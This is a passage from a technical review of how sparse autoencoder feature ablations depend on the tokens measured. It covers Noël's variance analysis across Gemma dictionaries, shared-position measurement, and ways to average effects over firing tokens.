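The first bracket comes from changing the token and the second from changing the dictionary. In an invented example, the reported effects are 0.50 and 0.20, so the feature looks much more important in dictionary 1. But if ablating dictionary 1's version at token $t$ gives 0.22, then 0.28 of the difference comes from the token and only 0.02 from the dictionary. Noël's experiments measure how often peaks differ between dictionaries, and how much of the difference in effects between dictionaries disappears when all of them are measured at the same tokens.

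### Peaks in Google's dictionaries

Noël compared six Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on layer 12 of the same model, in three widths and at two levels of sparsity, which gives 15 pairs of dictionaries. Feature numbers don't correspond across dictionaries, so Noël matched features by decoder direction, pairing two if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was above a threshold.

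Matched features had the same peak token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Agreement rose with the similarity of the features' directions, from about 11% for cosines between 0.5 and 0.6 to at best 60.2% for near-duplicates (cosines above 0.9). Near-duplicates made up about a third of all matches. Even in the best case, a researcher who ablates two near-duplicates at their peaks will use different tokens about 40% of the time.

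Some of these disagreements could be near-ties. If a feature's two highest activations are 20.1 and 20.0, a tiny difference between encoders is enough to swap them. Noël therefore also compared each feature's six strongest tokens. In two comparisons of released dictionaries, the average overlap (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.40 and 0.36, or about three shared tokens out of six. Even when two tokens have nearly equal activations, ablating the feature at one may have a different effect from ablating it at the other.

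A more serious complication is that decoder directions don't show when features fire. Two features could have the same direction but respond to different text, and it is debatable whether they would then be the same feature. The agreement figures don't distinguish this case from a single feature whose peak has moved.

### Six dictionaries with one starting point

Peaking at different tokens distorts a comparison between dictionaries only if the effects of ablation at those tokens also differ. To measure the distortion, Noël needed several dictionaries in which feature 500, for example, is the same feature in each. Ordinary training runs don't produce such dictionaries.

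Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They then matched features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder vector gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

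Only 42% of features met this standard. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, and TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU ones. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable.

Other settings give higher figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Even so, matching features across seeds would exclude some of them and leave only the pairs on which the dictionaries already agreed.

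Noël avoided matching by starting six TopK SAEs from the same random weights, so that each feature number began as the same direction in all six. One is a baseline, and each of the others changes one training choice:

- the learning rate
- the order of the training data
- the number of active features per token, 41 instead of 82
- how far decoder directions may move from their starting points, with a loose limit in one SAE and a tighter one in another

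The last two use a "soft-frozen" decoder, one of the baselines that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* to judge whether training an SAE achieves anything. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than partly frozen ones in all 30 of their comparisons, but were significantly better at causal editing in only 20.

Noël trained six dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and another six on Gemma-3-1B. In a corpus of 384 sequences, the peak token was the same across dictionaries for 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B, where chance would give about 3.5%, and for 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B.

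Features that start training in the same direction can end up different. The median cosine between a feature's starting and final directions was 0.231 in the baseline and 0.800 in the SAE with the loose limit, or angles of about 77 and 37 degrees. Two directions at those angles from the same starting point are at least about 40 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is at most 0.77 and could be far lower. A typical feature and the feature with the same number in the other SAE might therefore fail the 0.7 test that Paulo and Belrose used. The low peak agreement is consistent with this, since it is close to the 11% that Noël found for released features with cosines between 0.5 and 0.6.

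It may be possible to repeat the experiment on better dictionaries without training new ones. Noël writes that only newly trained SAEs will work, because every public collection varies the seed along with width and sparsity. But Paulo and Belrose report that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope was initialised with the same seed. The same seed doesn't ensure the same starting directions when widths differ, since a wider dictionary needs more random numbers, but three of Noël's 15 pairs have equal widths. If those pairs started from the same directions, a researcher could compare the features that have the same number in each dictionary. Truly independent dictionaries might then agree on peaks even less often than Noël found.

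### Splitting the variance

Noël used generalizability theory to separate the influence of the token from that of the dictionary. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book on how far test scores depend on things other than the person being tested. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applies it to automated essay scoring, with 300 people, two tasks and 24 versions of the scoring software. Scores are dependable if they vary a lot between people and little between versions of the software. Noël's analysis replaces people with features and versions of the software with dictionaries.

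The effect of ablating feature $f$ from dictionary $k$ at token $t$, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$y_{fkt} = \mu + A_f + B_k + (AB)_{fk} + e_{fkt} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $A_f$ is the part that belongs to feature $f$ in every dictionary. $B_k$ raises or lowers all of dictionary $k$'s features equally. $(AB)_{fk}$ is specific to feature $f$ in dictionary $k$, and $e_{fkt}$ varies from token to token. The last four terms have variances $v_a$, $v_b$, $v_{ab}$ and $v_e$.

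If every feature had twice the effect in one dictionary, only $B_k$ would change. But if feature 7 mattered and feature 8 didn't in one dictionary, and the reverse held in another, the disagreement would increase $v_{ab}$, the feature-by-dictionary component. A large $v_{ab}$ means a researcher's ranking of features depends on which dictionary they use.

Noël's first analysis covered 200 features in all six Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, measuring each dictionary's version of a feature at the six tokens where it fired most strongly in a corpus of 96 sequences. The variance divided as follows.

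| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---:|
| Features ($v_a$) | 16.9% |
| Dictionaries ($v_b$) | 3.2% |
| Feature-by-dictionary ($v_{ab}$) | 12.5% |
| Tokens within a feature and dictionary ($v_e$) | 67.4% |

From these components one can calculate the generalizability coefficient,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens measured per feature. This is roughly the correlation one would expect if another researcher measured the same features in another dictionary of the same kind. The dictionary term $v_b$ is absent because moving all features up or down together doesn't affect their ranking. With $n = 6$, the table gives $16.9/(16.9 + 12.5 + 11.2)$, or about 0.42. With one token per feature, it would be only 0.17.

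Noël first concluded from these results that causal importance isn't a property of the feature, because the feature-by-dictionary term accounted for nearly as much variance as the features themselves. Noël later retracted this. The tokens were chosen separately for each dictionary, so the 12.5% mixed differences in how features behaved across dictionaries with differences in where they were measured.

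Random differences between tokens would not inflate $v_{ab}$ by themselves. The usual estimate is

$$\hat{v}_{ab} = \frac{MS_{ab} - MS_e}{n} ,$$

where $MS_{ab}$ measures how much a feature's average effect varies between dictionaries, over and above the main effects, and $MS_e$ is the variation expected from sampling tokens. The subtraction removes ordinary sampling noise. Tokens inflate $v_{ab}$ if one dictionary's strongest tokens differ as a group from another's. For example, a feature's six strongest tokens may all come from a single article in one dictionary and from a different article in another.

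### Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens

Noël then repeated the measurements at shared positions. The rule takes the lowest of a feature's six activations at each token and picks the tokens where this minimum is highest:

$$t^{\text{shared}}_f = \arg\max_{t \in C}\; \min_k\, a^{(k)}_f(t) .$$

As before, Noël measures each feature at the six tokens that rank highest by this rule. No single dictionary determines the tokens, and the feature is active in all six wherever Noël measures it.

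With 384 sequences, the feature-by-dictionary component on Gemma-2-2B fell from 7.6% of the variance to 0.0%, and the generalizability coefficient rose by 0.130 (95% confidence interval 0.074 to 0.208). On Gemma-3-1B, the component fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, and the coefficient rose by 0.138 (0.024 to 0.290). Both designs used the same features. Most of the apparent difference between dictionaries in which features matter was therefore associated with the tokens at which Noël had measured them.

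The 0.0% means that Noël could not detect any remaining interaction, though there may have been some. The estimate of $v_{ab}$ can be negative by chance, and Noël follows the usual practice of reporting negative estimates as zero. When Noël retrained one set with the same seed, the variance components changed by up to 1.8 percentage points, so the gap between 0.0% and 2.4% isn't much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

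At shared positions, a token's general sensitivity affects all six dictionaries alike, so it cancels out of $MS_{ab}$ and must also be removed from $MS_e$. Otherwise the estimate will be too low by the variance between tokens divided by $n$. If tokens account for 67.4% of the variance, this error could be as large as 11 percentage points, about the size of the interaction that disappeared. Noël describes the design as crossed, and a correct crossed analysis gives the shared token its own term. The coefficient has only one residual term, so this step in the code is the best place to start checking the result.

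Shared tokens could also make dictionaries agree for reasons unrelated to their features. When a model gives many continuations similar probabilities, almost any edit will change its prediction. If a feature number were assigned to several such tokens, ablating the feature with that number would have a large effect in all six dictionaries, even if the six features had little in common. To test this, one could ablate randomly chosen active features at the same tokens. If their effects agreed across dictionaries just as well, the tokens would explain the agreement better than the features.

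### A different rule and more text

The rule for shared positions tends to choose tokens on which the dictionaries agree. Suppose a feature's activations at two tokens are:

| Token | Activations in the six dictionaries | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| X | 20, 19, 18, 18, 17, 1 | 1 | 15.5 |
| Y | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

The rule ranks Y above X, although five dictionaries respond much more strongly to X. The dictionaries differ most on tokens like X, so leaving those tokens out could make the remaining effects look more consistent than they are.

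Noël checked this with another rule, after first writing down which outcomes would count against the repair. The new rule collects the strongest tokens from every dictionary, keeps those where the feature is active in all six, and ranks them by mean activation. In the example, it would choose X.

On Gemma-2-2B, the interaction was again 0.0%, and the coefficient rose by 0.085 (0.037 to 0.151). On Gemma-3-1B, the interaction was 6.3%, about half of the original 11.9%, and the coefficient rose by 0.037, with an interval that includes zero (−0.046 to 0.171). Only 36 features remained in that analysis, so the weaker result may partly reflect a lack of data. Still, the fall to 2.4% on Gemma-3-1B depends on how one chooses the shared tokens.

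Both rules require tokens at which all six versions of a feature fire. Under the first rule, 131 of the 240 features sampled on Gemma-2-2B (55%) had such a token, as did 85 of the 240 sampled on Gemma-3-1B (35%). Fewer had the six tokens needed for the variance analysis (93 on Gemma-2-2B).

Noël argues that this filter can't have produced the improvement, because it applies to both sides of the comparison. The excluded features also tend to be those whose peaks agree least, so the original interaction was probably larger in the full sample. On Gemma-3-1B, for instance, features that qualified only with more text had an interaction of 32.3%, compared with 10.6% for those that qualified from the start. The argument is sound, but these experiments can't show whether shared positions would help with the excluded features, and a researcher can't apply the repair to a feature that has no shared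 position.

Noël tested corpora of three sizes and found that disagreements about the peak increased as the corpus grew.

| Sequences | Same peak, Gemma-2-2B | Same peak, Gemma-3-1B | Gain in coefficient, Gemma-2-2B | Gain in coefficient, Gemma-3-1B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% | 0.082 | 0.046 |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 0.186 | 0.362 |

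More text gives each dictionary more candidates for its maximum, so two dictionaries have more chances to peak at different tokens. The gain from shared positions also grows because a larger corpus brings more of the less consistent features into the analysis. The 62 Gemma-2-2B features that qualified at every corpus size had gains of 0.082, 0.110 and 0.110, and the 32 such features on Gemma-3-1B had gains of 0.046, 0.082 and 0.176. These figures support Noël's claim, which is only that the problem doesn't disappear with more data.

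### The variation between tokens

Tokens account for 67.4% of the variance, the largest share in the table. Activation, activation rank and position in the sequence explain almost none of that share ($R^2 = 0.005$), so a researcher can't correct for the choice of token with a formula based on them. Measuring all the dictionaries at the same tokens requires no such formula.

The 67.4% figure needs an update. Noël presents it as a current result in the main text, but an appendix includes the same number in the table from the 96-sequence analysis, which Noël describes there as superseded. That analysis used each dictionary's own strongest tokens and led to the retracted conclusion. The broad point that effects vary widely between tokens may well hold up, but 67.4% is a provisional estimate for six strong tokens per feature in six small dictionaries.

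### How far the result can be trusted

Noël is the sole author, and AI agents wrote and ran the analysis code. No one appears to have replicated the experiments or published a reply. Noël is unusually open about the project's errors. He withdrew five claims during the project, and every mechanism that had seemed to explain the results with 96 sequences failed with 384. An error in the sampling code also caused one comparison between two corpus sizes to use two sets of 240 features with only seven in common. Noël corrected the affected numbers and added a check for such mismatches. Reporting these errors makes the final results more credible, but the failed explanations also show how easily small samples can produce convincing patterns in this kind of work.

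Each SAE was trained on only 12 million tokens, while Google used billions for Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes independent dictionaries more alike, so fully trained SAEs might learn more similar features and have less interaction to remove. Google's released dictionaries also peak at different tokens, so the mismatch doesn't depend on Noël's small SAEs, but the evidence that using shared positions corrects the comparison comes entirely from the small ones.

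All six SAEs in each set also share one seed, so the analysis can't measure how much results vary between seeds. This variation can be large in other studies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 benchmark scores. For 15 of the scores, differences between variants made up less than 10% of the variance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports a similar problem with scores for written explanations of features, where the list of top-scoring features changes with the corpus even when the average score stays almost the same.

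Both of Noël's models belong to Google's Gemma family, which may be a favourable case. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much ablating them raised the model's loss, then checked whether the top 50 had counterparts in SAEs trained from other seeds. On Gemma-2-2B, 87% did. On GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5% to 11% did, although about half of all features in those dictionaries had counterparts.

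Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations in these models, which put most of the variance in the residual stream along one direction. A TopK SAE can build that direction from many combinations of features, and the combination differs between training runs. This mainly affects the top-ranked features, so it doesn't conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the predictive signal in GPT-2. In such models, however, a researcher comparing the most important features of two independent dictionaries would often have no matching feature to measure at any token.

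### Differences that remain at a shared token

The size of the edit can also differ between two dictionaries at the same token. Removing one feature takes away more in Noël's SAE with 41 active features than in the baseline with 82, and the largest differences in effect from the soft-frozen dictionaries, with a ratio of up to 2.3, were in comparisons involving this SAE. A difference that applies equally to all features in a dictionary doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons of average effects between dictionaries.

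When edits are corrected for size, the comparison can depend on which measure of size is matched. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary and the group of features fixed but calculated the activations in two ways. They used each set of activations to push the model from one answer towards another, such as from "is" to "are". On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the effects of the two edits differed by 0.181 logits on average when the edits had the same total size across tokens, but by only 0.021 when they were scaled to cause the same KL divergence.

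In another test, with 24 inputs where the choice was between "himself" and "herself", the two edits pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their strength differently over the tokens. The average gap was 0.085 logits when their total size was matched and 0.012 when their size was matched at each token. The sample is small, and the edits swapped groups of features between sentences instead of removing single features. But the test shows that where an edit is strong can affect a comparison even when both edits use the same dictionary.

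The closest independent test of whether ablations agree across dictionaries involves no peak tokens and no language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from every token of an image, did the same with its match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

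$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2} .$$

The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Many matched features therefore have different effects even when every token is included, so using the same token for both dictionaries won't always make them agree. This doesn't contradict Noël's near-zero interaction at shared positions, because Li's SAEs started from different seeds and Li's test compares the whole change in output, whereas Noël's compares only its size.

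Li also found a way to predict which pairs will pass from their activations at the ablated layer alone, by calculating

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li predicts a pass if the result is at most 0.25. This prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.95$ need $\rho$ to be at least 0.92 to pass. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the result is 0.86 and the pair fails, even though its decoder directions are nearly identical.

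Noël matched released features using only $c$. Calculating $\rho$ and $r$ for the same pairs would help show whether the features in a pair respond to different text or merely rank a few strong tokens differently. This would require no ablations, only the activations Noël already needed to find the peaks.

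## Averaging over firing tokens and sampling at random

Researchers can avoid relying on one token by ablating a feature at many tokens and averaging the effects. They can take the average in several ways, and the results for the same feature can differ by a factor of thousands.

### Three averages

Let $C$ be the corpus, $F$ the set of tokens at which the feature fires, and $|C|$ and $|F|$ the number of tokens in each. $E(t)$ is the effect of ablating the feature at token $t$ alone. Three possible averages are

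$$\bar{E}_{\text{fire}} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} E(t), \qquad \bar{E}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} E(t), \qquad \bar{E}_{\text{act}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in F} a(t)\,E(t)}{\sum_{t \in F} a(t)} .$$

The hypothetical feature fires at 100 of 200,000 tokens. Ablating it produces a KL divergence of 0.50 at one of those tokens, 0.10 at nine and 0.02 at the other ninety.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value |
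|---|---|---:|
| Effect at the peak | How large is the effect where the feature is strongest? | 0.50 |
| Activation-weighted mean | How large is the effect on average, if stronger firings count for more? | 0.078 |
| Mean over firing tokens | How large is the effect on average when the feature fires? | 0.032 |
| Mean over all tokens | How much does the feature affect this kind of text, per token? | 0.000016 |

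Zero ablation changes nothing at a silent token, so the mean over all tokens equals the mean over firing tokens multiplied by the firing rate, here $0.0005 \times 0.032$. This no longer holds under mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its corpus average. The invented feature's average activation is 0.00145, so mean ablation would add that much of the feature at the 199,900 tokens where it was absent. Such small edits would barely change the KL divergence. But the additions sum to as much as the removals, so for a signed readout such as a logit, their effects would cancel to first order if the model were equally sensitive everywhere. When sensitivity varies, the mean first-order effect is $-\mathrm{Cov}(a, g)$, where $a$ is activation and $g$ is sensitivity. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* separates out this covariance.

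Multiplying by the firing rate can also reorder features. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often features fire with whether they count as causal, across 20 SAEs. In three types of SAE, including the standard ReLU type, rarer features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs the correlation was +0.74. The paper attributes this exception to TopK's selection rule, which ties how often a feature fires to its average strength. The paper's gradient-based estimates are sensitive to that strength. Ranking features by their mean over all tokens could therefore move causal features down in the first three types and up in TopK SAEs.

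Noël suggests considering the activation-weighted mean, among other replacements for a single number. Unlike the mean over firing tokens, it gives little weight to tokens where the feature fires weakly. Suppose a slightly different encoder made the invented feature fire at 1,000 further tokens, with an activation of 0.01 and almost no effect. The mean over firing tokens would fall from 0.032 to 0.003, although nothing important had changed. The activation-weighted mean would fall only from 0.078 to 0.075, and the mean over all tokens would stay the same.

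This sensitivity to weak firings matters when researchers compare dictionaries. Suppose a second dictionary has a version of the same feature that fires only at the ten strongest tokens, with the same effects there. Its mean effect over firing tokens is 0.14, more than four times that of the first version, but its mean over all tokens is 0.000007, less than half that of the first. The second version has a smaller total effect, concentrated on fewer tokens, so saying that it "matters more" or "matters less" is meaningless unless the researcher specifies which average they used.

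### Drawing a sample

Computing any of these averages exactly requires an ablation at every firing token. A sample gives an estimate from fewer runs.

The simplest method is to draw tokens at random from the whole corpus. This gives an unbiased estimate of the mean over all tokens, but a researcher would need 20,000 draws to expect ten firings of the invented feature. Udell sampled random web text this way, and the averages showed only noise. The researcher also doesn't need to ablate at silent tokens. One pass of the model and SAE over the corpus gives every feature's activation at every token, and the researcher can record an effect of zero wherever the activation is zero. They can then sample only from the firing tokens and multiply the mean effect by the firing rate.

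One advantage of sampling at random from the whole corpus is that the dictionary does not affect which tokens are drawn. Two dictionaries can therefore share one sample, as they can with shared positions, and a feature that does not fire in one of them contributes a zero for that dictionary. Sampling from firing tokens lacks this advantage because each SAE's encoder determines where its features fire.

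A random sample of the firing tokens can be used to estimate $\bar{E}_{\text{fire}}$, but small samples can be misleading when a few tokens have much larger effects than the rest. A sample of ten of the invented feature's 100 firing tokens has a one-in-three chance of containing only weak firings, which gives an estimate of 0.02. It has a one-in-ten chance of including the peak, which gives an estimate of at least 0.068, more than twice the true value. It takes about 40 tokens to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the mean.

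A researcher can do better by dividing the firing tokens into activation levels, sampling the same number from each, and weighting each level by its size:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{fire}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{|F|}\, \hat{E}_b ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of firing tokens at level $b$ and $\hat{E}_b$ is the average effect in the sample from that level. For the invented feature, one token per level is enough to get the exact answer, since all tokens at a level have the same effect: $0.01 \times 0.50 + 0.09 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.032$. The weights are essential. Without them the three measurements average 0.207, more than six times too high.

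Real features won't be as tidy as the invented one. Sampling by level helps if activation predicts effect, but Noël found almost no such relationship among each feature's six strongest tokens. The relationship could be stronger over the full range of activations. If there were none at all, taking equal samples from three levels the size of the invented feature's would make the variance of the estimate about 2.5 times as large as with random sampling, because a third of the sample would have to represent 90% of the tokens. A researcher can reduce this risk by taking more tokens from the larger levels. But equal samples also show how the effect changes with activation, which may be more useful than a precise average.

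Firings in the same passage are not independent, and because they cluster, 50 of them may all come from a single article. If ten tokens come from each of five passages and effects within a passage have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 measurements give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Spreading the sample over more passages is better, but taking one token from each gives extra weight to passages where the feature fires rarely, unless the researcher corrects for it.

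### Single-token features, averaged over every firing

Cho and colleagues did the largest study that averages over firing tokens. They ran each model on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, measured the change in the logit of the feature's word, and excluded features that fired fewer than five times.

They required each control's average activation when firing to be within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. In each layer, they tested whether removing single-token features lowered the logit more than removing controls did, and corrected for running 208 tests. The difference was significant in 178. The medians below pool features from all layers. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token, and Llama Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Llama models.

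| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant difference | Median logit change, single-token features | Median logit change, controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
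| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

Most of these effects are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the word by about 0.24%, while the median change for Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by 31%. The means are much larger than the medians. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the mean change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last, so a minority of features must account for most of the effect. A significant result in all 26 layers shows that the difference is consistent, but the result could be significant even if a typical feature had little effect.

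The controls may also make the test too easy. Cho and colleagues measure each control at the single-token feature's positions, but the matching rule doesn't require the control to be active there, so many controls may have had nothing to remove. The median changes of 0.00000 in two of the seven rows are consistent with this. If so, the test largely compares removing a feature with removing nothing, and matching the activations achieves little.

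They also ran a stricter comparison for nine combinations of SAE and layer, using controls whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the model's vector for the same word. Such controls seem more likely to be active on the word, and removing some of them had sizeable effects. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the logit by 1.908 on average, and removing the controls lowered it by 1.318. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the decreases were 0.475 and 0.035. Removing the single-token features did significantly more damage in eight of the nine comparisons. However, few other features were as closely aligned with the word, so even the nearest controls were often a poor match.

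Cho and colleagues found a difference in the lowest quartile of activation, but the quartiles appear to divide features, not tokens. The appendix lists 2,626 pairs of a feature and its controls for Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, and 4,574 for BatchTopK. These are exactly the numbers of single-token features found in the two sets of SAEs, so each feature seems to appear once, with its firings already averaged. If so, the lowest quartile contains features that are weak overall. The result helps to rule out the idea that only strongly active features do damage, but it doesn't show what happens when a strong feature fires weakly.

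Averages over firing tokens are hard to compare across dictionaries. Cho and colleagues tested TopK SAEs of the same width on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B and found an average logit change of −0.152 with 25 active features per token, −0.094 with 50, −0.060 with 75 and −0.036 with 100. They suggest that each feature becomes more necessary when features compete for fewer active slots. But a looser limit also lets features fire at more tokens, and if the extra firings are weak, they pull the average towards zero even if the effects at the original tokens are unchanged. Measuring all four SAEs at the tokens where the strictest one fires would help separate these explanations. JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned threshold for each feature instead of a fixed limit, showed no clear trend.

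### All the firings of one feature

Averaging can also show what a feature does, if the researcher tracks which tokens the effect comes from. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of a model's attention layers, before they are added to the residual stream. In a two-layer model, they found a feature that predicts "board" by induction, or repeating a sequence that appeared earlier. After a text has mentioned a blackboard, for example, the feature fires at the next "black".

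They put the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ablated this feature at every token where it fired in a corpus of 10 million tokens, and recorded the change in loss. Tokens where the next word was "board" accounted for 82% of the total increase.

A measurement at the peak could show that the feature helps predict "board" in one text, but not whether most of its effect comes from such texts. The 82% also includes the weak firings, where the feature's meaning is less clear. Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule to detect "board" induction, and it agreed well with the feature at high activations but missed many of the weaker firings. Some of these were looser cases of the same pattern. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that the dictionary was too small, with about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so that one feature has to help represent several things.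 Whatever the cause, the weak firings on other material can't have contributed a large share of the total damage.

The figure depends on using loss as the readout. Removing a feature that promotes "board" may lower the loss where the text continues with some other word, which would offset some of the damage elsewhere. The figure also comes from a single feature, presented as a clear example. Still, the method would work for any feature whose label predicts a particular next token. It took little compute here because the SAE was on the model's last attention layer, so one run measures every firing in a passage separately, as in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues.

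### How many tokens are enough

Noël's variance components from 96 sequences give a rough answer for someone who wants to rank features. In the generalizability coefficient, averaging over $n$ tokens shrinks only the token component, 67.4%:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{16.9}{16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4/n} .$$

The calculations here use numbers that Noël has since replaced. The last column of the table shows the results with the feature-by-dictionary interaction (12.5) set to zero and the other components unchanged, which is a crude guess at what would happen if all dictionaries used the same tokens.

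| Tokens per feature | Coefficient with the published components | Coefficient with no interaction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Going from one token to six raises the coefficient substantially. But with the published components, no number of tokens can raise it above 0.57, because more tokens don't reduce the interaction. Twenty tokens bring it within 10% of that limit. If the true interaction is zero, 16 tokens per feature are enough for a coefficient of 0.8 and 36 for 0.9.

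These numbers are probably too low for random draws. The 67.4% describes variation among each feature's strongest tokens, and a random sample would also include weak firings, which should increase the variation. The analysis also used the logarithm of the effect. Averaging logarithms gives less weight to large values and would give the invented feature an average of 0.024 instead of 0.032. Cho and colleagues accept as few as five firings, which by either standard is a small sample for a statement about an individual feature, though less of a problem for their comparisons of whole layers.

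A researcher who wants to compare groups of features needs fewer tokens per feature. With the same variance components and a budget of 600 ablations, measuring 100 features at six tokens each gives a group average with a variance of $(29.4 + 67.4/6)/100 \approx 0.41$, while measuring 600 features at one token each gives $(29.4 + 67.4)/600 \approx 0.16$. The 29.4 is the sum of the feature and interaction components, which can't be told apart within one dictionary. It is therefore better to spend the budget on more features, if the dictionary has enough of them.

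This partly supports the design of Liu and Deng, who ablated many features at one token each. But adding features only reduces random error. If every token is its feature's peak, the average over many features will accurately estimate the average effect at the peak. That average will still overstate the effect at an ordinary firing if effects tend to grow with activation. Drawing one random firing token per feature takes the same number of ablations and avoids this overstatement.

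### Objections to averaging

An average can hide a large effect that occurs rarely. A feature that changes the KL divergence by 3 at one token and by nothing at 999 others has the same mean effect, 0.003, as a feature that changes it by 0.003 at every token. A researcher looking for the cause of a particular output would care about the first feature and probably ignore the second. Conversely, a few tokens can make up most of an average, and a reader who sees only the average will not know.

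Reporting the distribution deals with both problems. For the invented feature, a report could give the median of 0.02, the ten tokens at 0.10 or above, and the maximum of 0.50. It could also show how the mean falls as the largest values are removed, from 0.032 to 0.027 without the peak and to 0.02 without the top ten tokens. Noël recommends this kind of curve for comparisons across features, where the problem can be severe. In one such comparison of two dictionaries, removing a single feature reduced the ratio of their variances from 42.1 to 7.2 but left the ratio of their medians unchanged.

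Tokens that a researcher would want to exclude sometimes dominate an average. In Delisle and Tan's importance rankings, which average over a whole corpus, the features that jointly rebuild the residual stream's dominant direction made up about 1% of each dictionary but accounted for 2 to 66 times that share of total importance. Most of the damage from removing the top-ranked features came from the parts of their directions that other features normally cancel out. Their high scores may therefore reflect how the SAE happened to divide up one direction rather than any concept the model uses.

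In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 features of this kind fire almost only at the start of a text. Leaving out the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so leaving out the first position protects a peak measurement but not always an average.

Averages also mix contexts in which a feature may have different effects. Signed readouts are the most vulnerable, because opposite effects can cancel. KL divergence avoids this cancellation, but its average doesn't show that the effects differ. Measuring only at the peak doesn't solve the problem either, since it shows one effect and misses the other. It helps to divide the tokens by context before averaging, much as Kissane and colleagues separated the cases in which "board" came next. This requires some idea of which contexts to separate, and dividing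 the tokens too finely leaves few measurements in each group.

A related objection is that the average depends on the corpus. A feature for Python code will have a different average in a collection of software than in Wikipedia articles, and no corpus is right for every purpose. The peak depends on the corpus just as much. But as more text of the same kind is added, the mean over firing tokens approaches a fixed value, while the maximum activation never falls and may keep rising, and the peak token can keep changing. A researcher who reports the average therefore only has to say what kind of text it was taken over.

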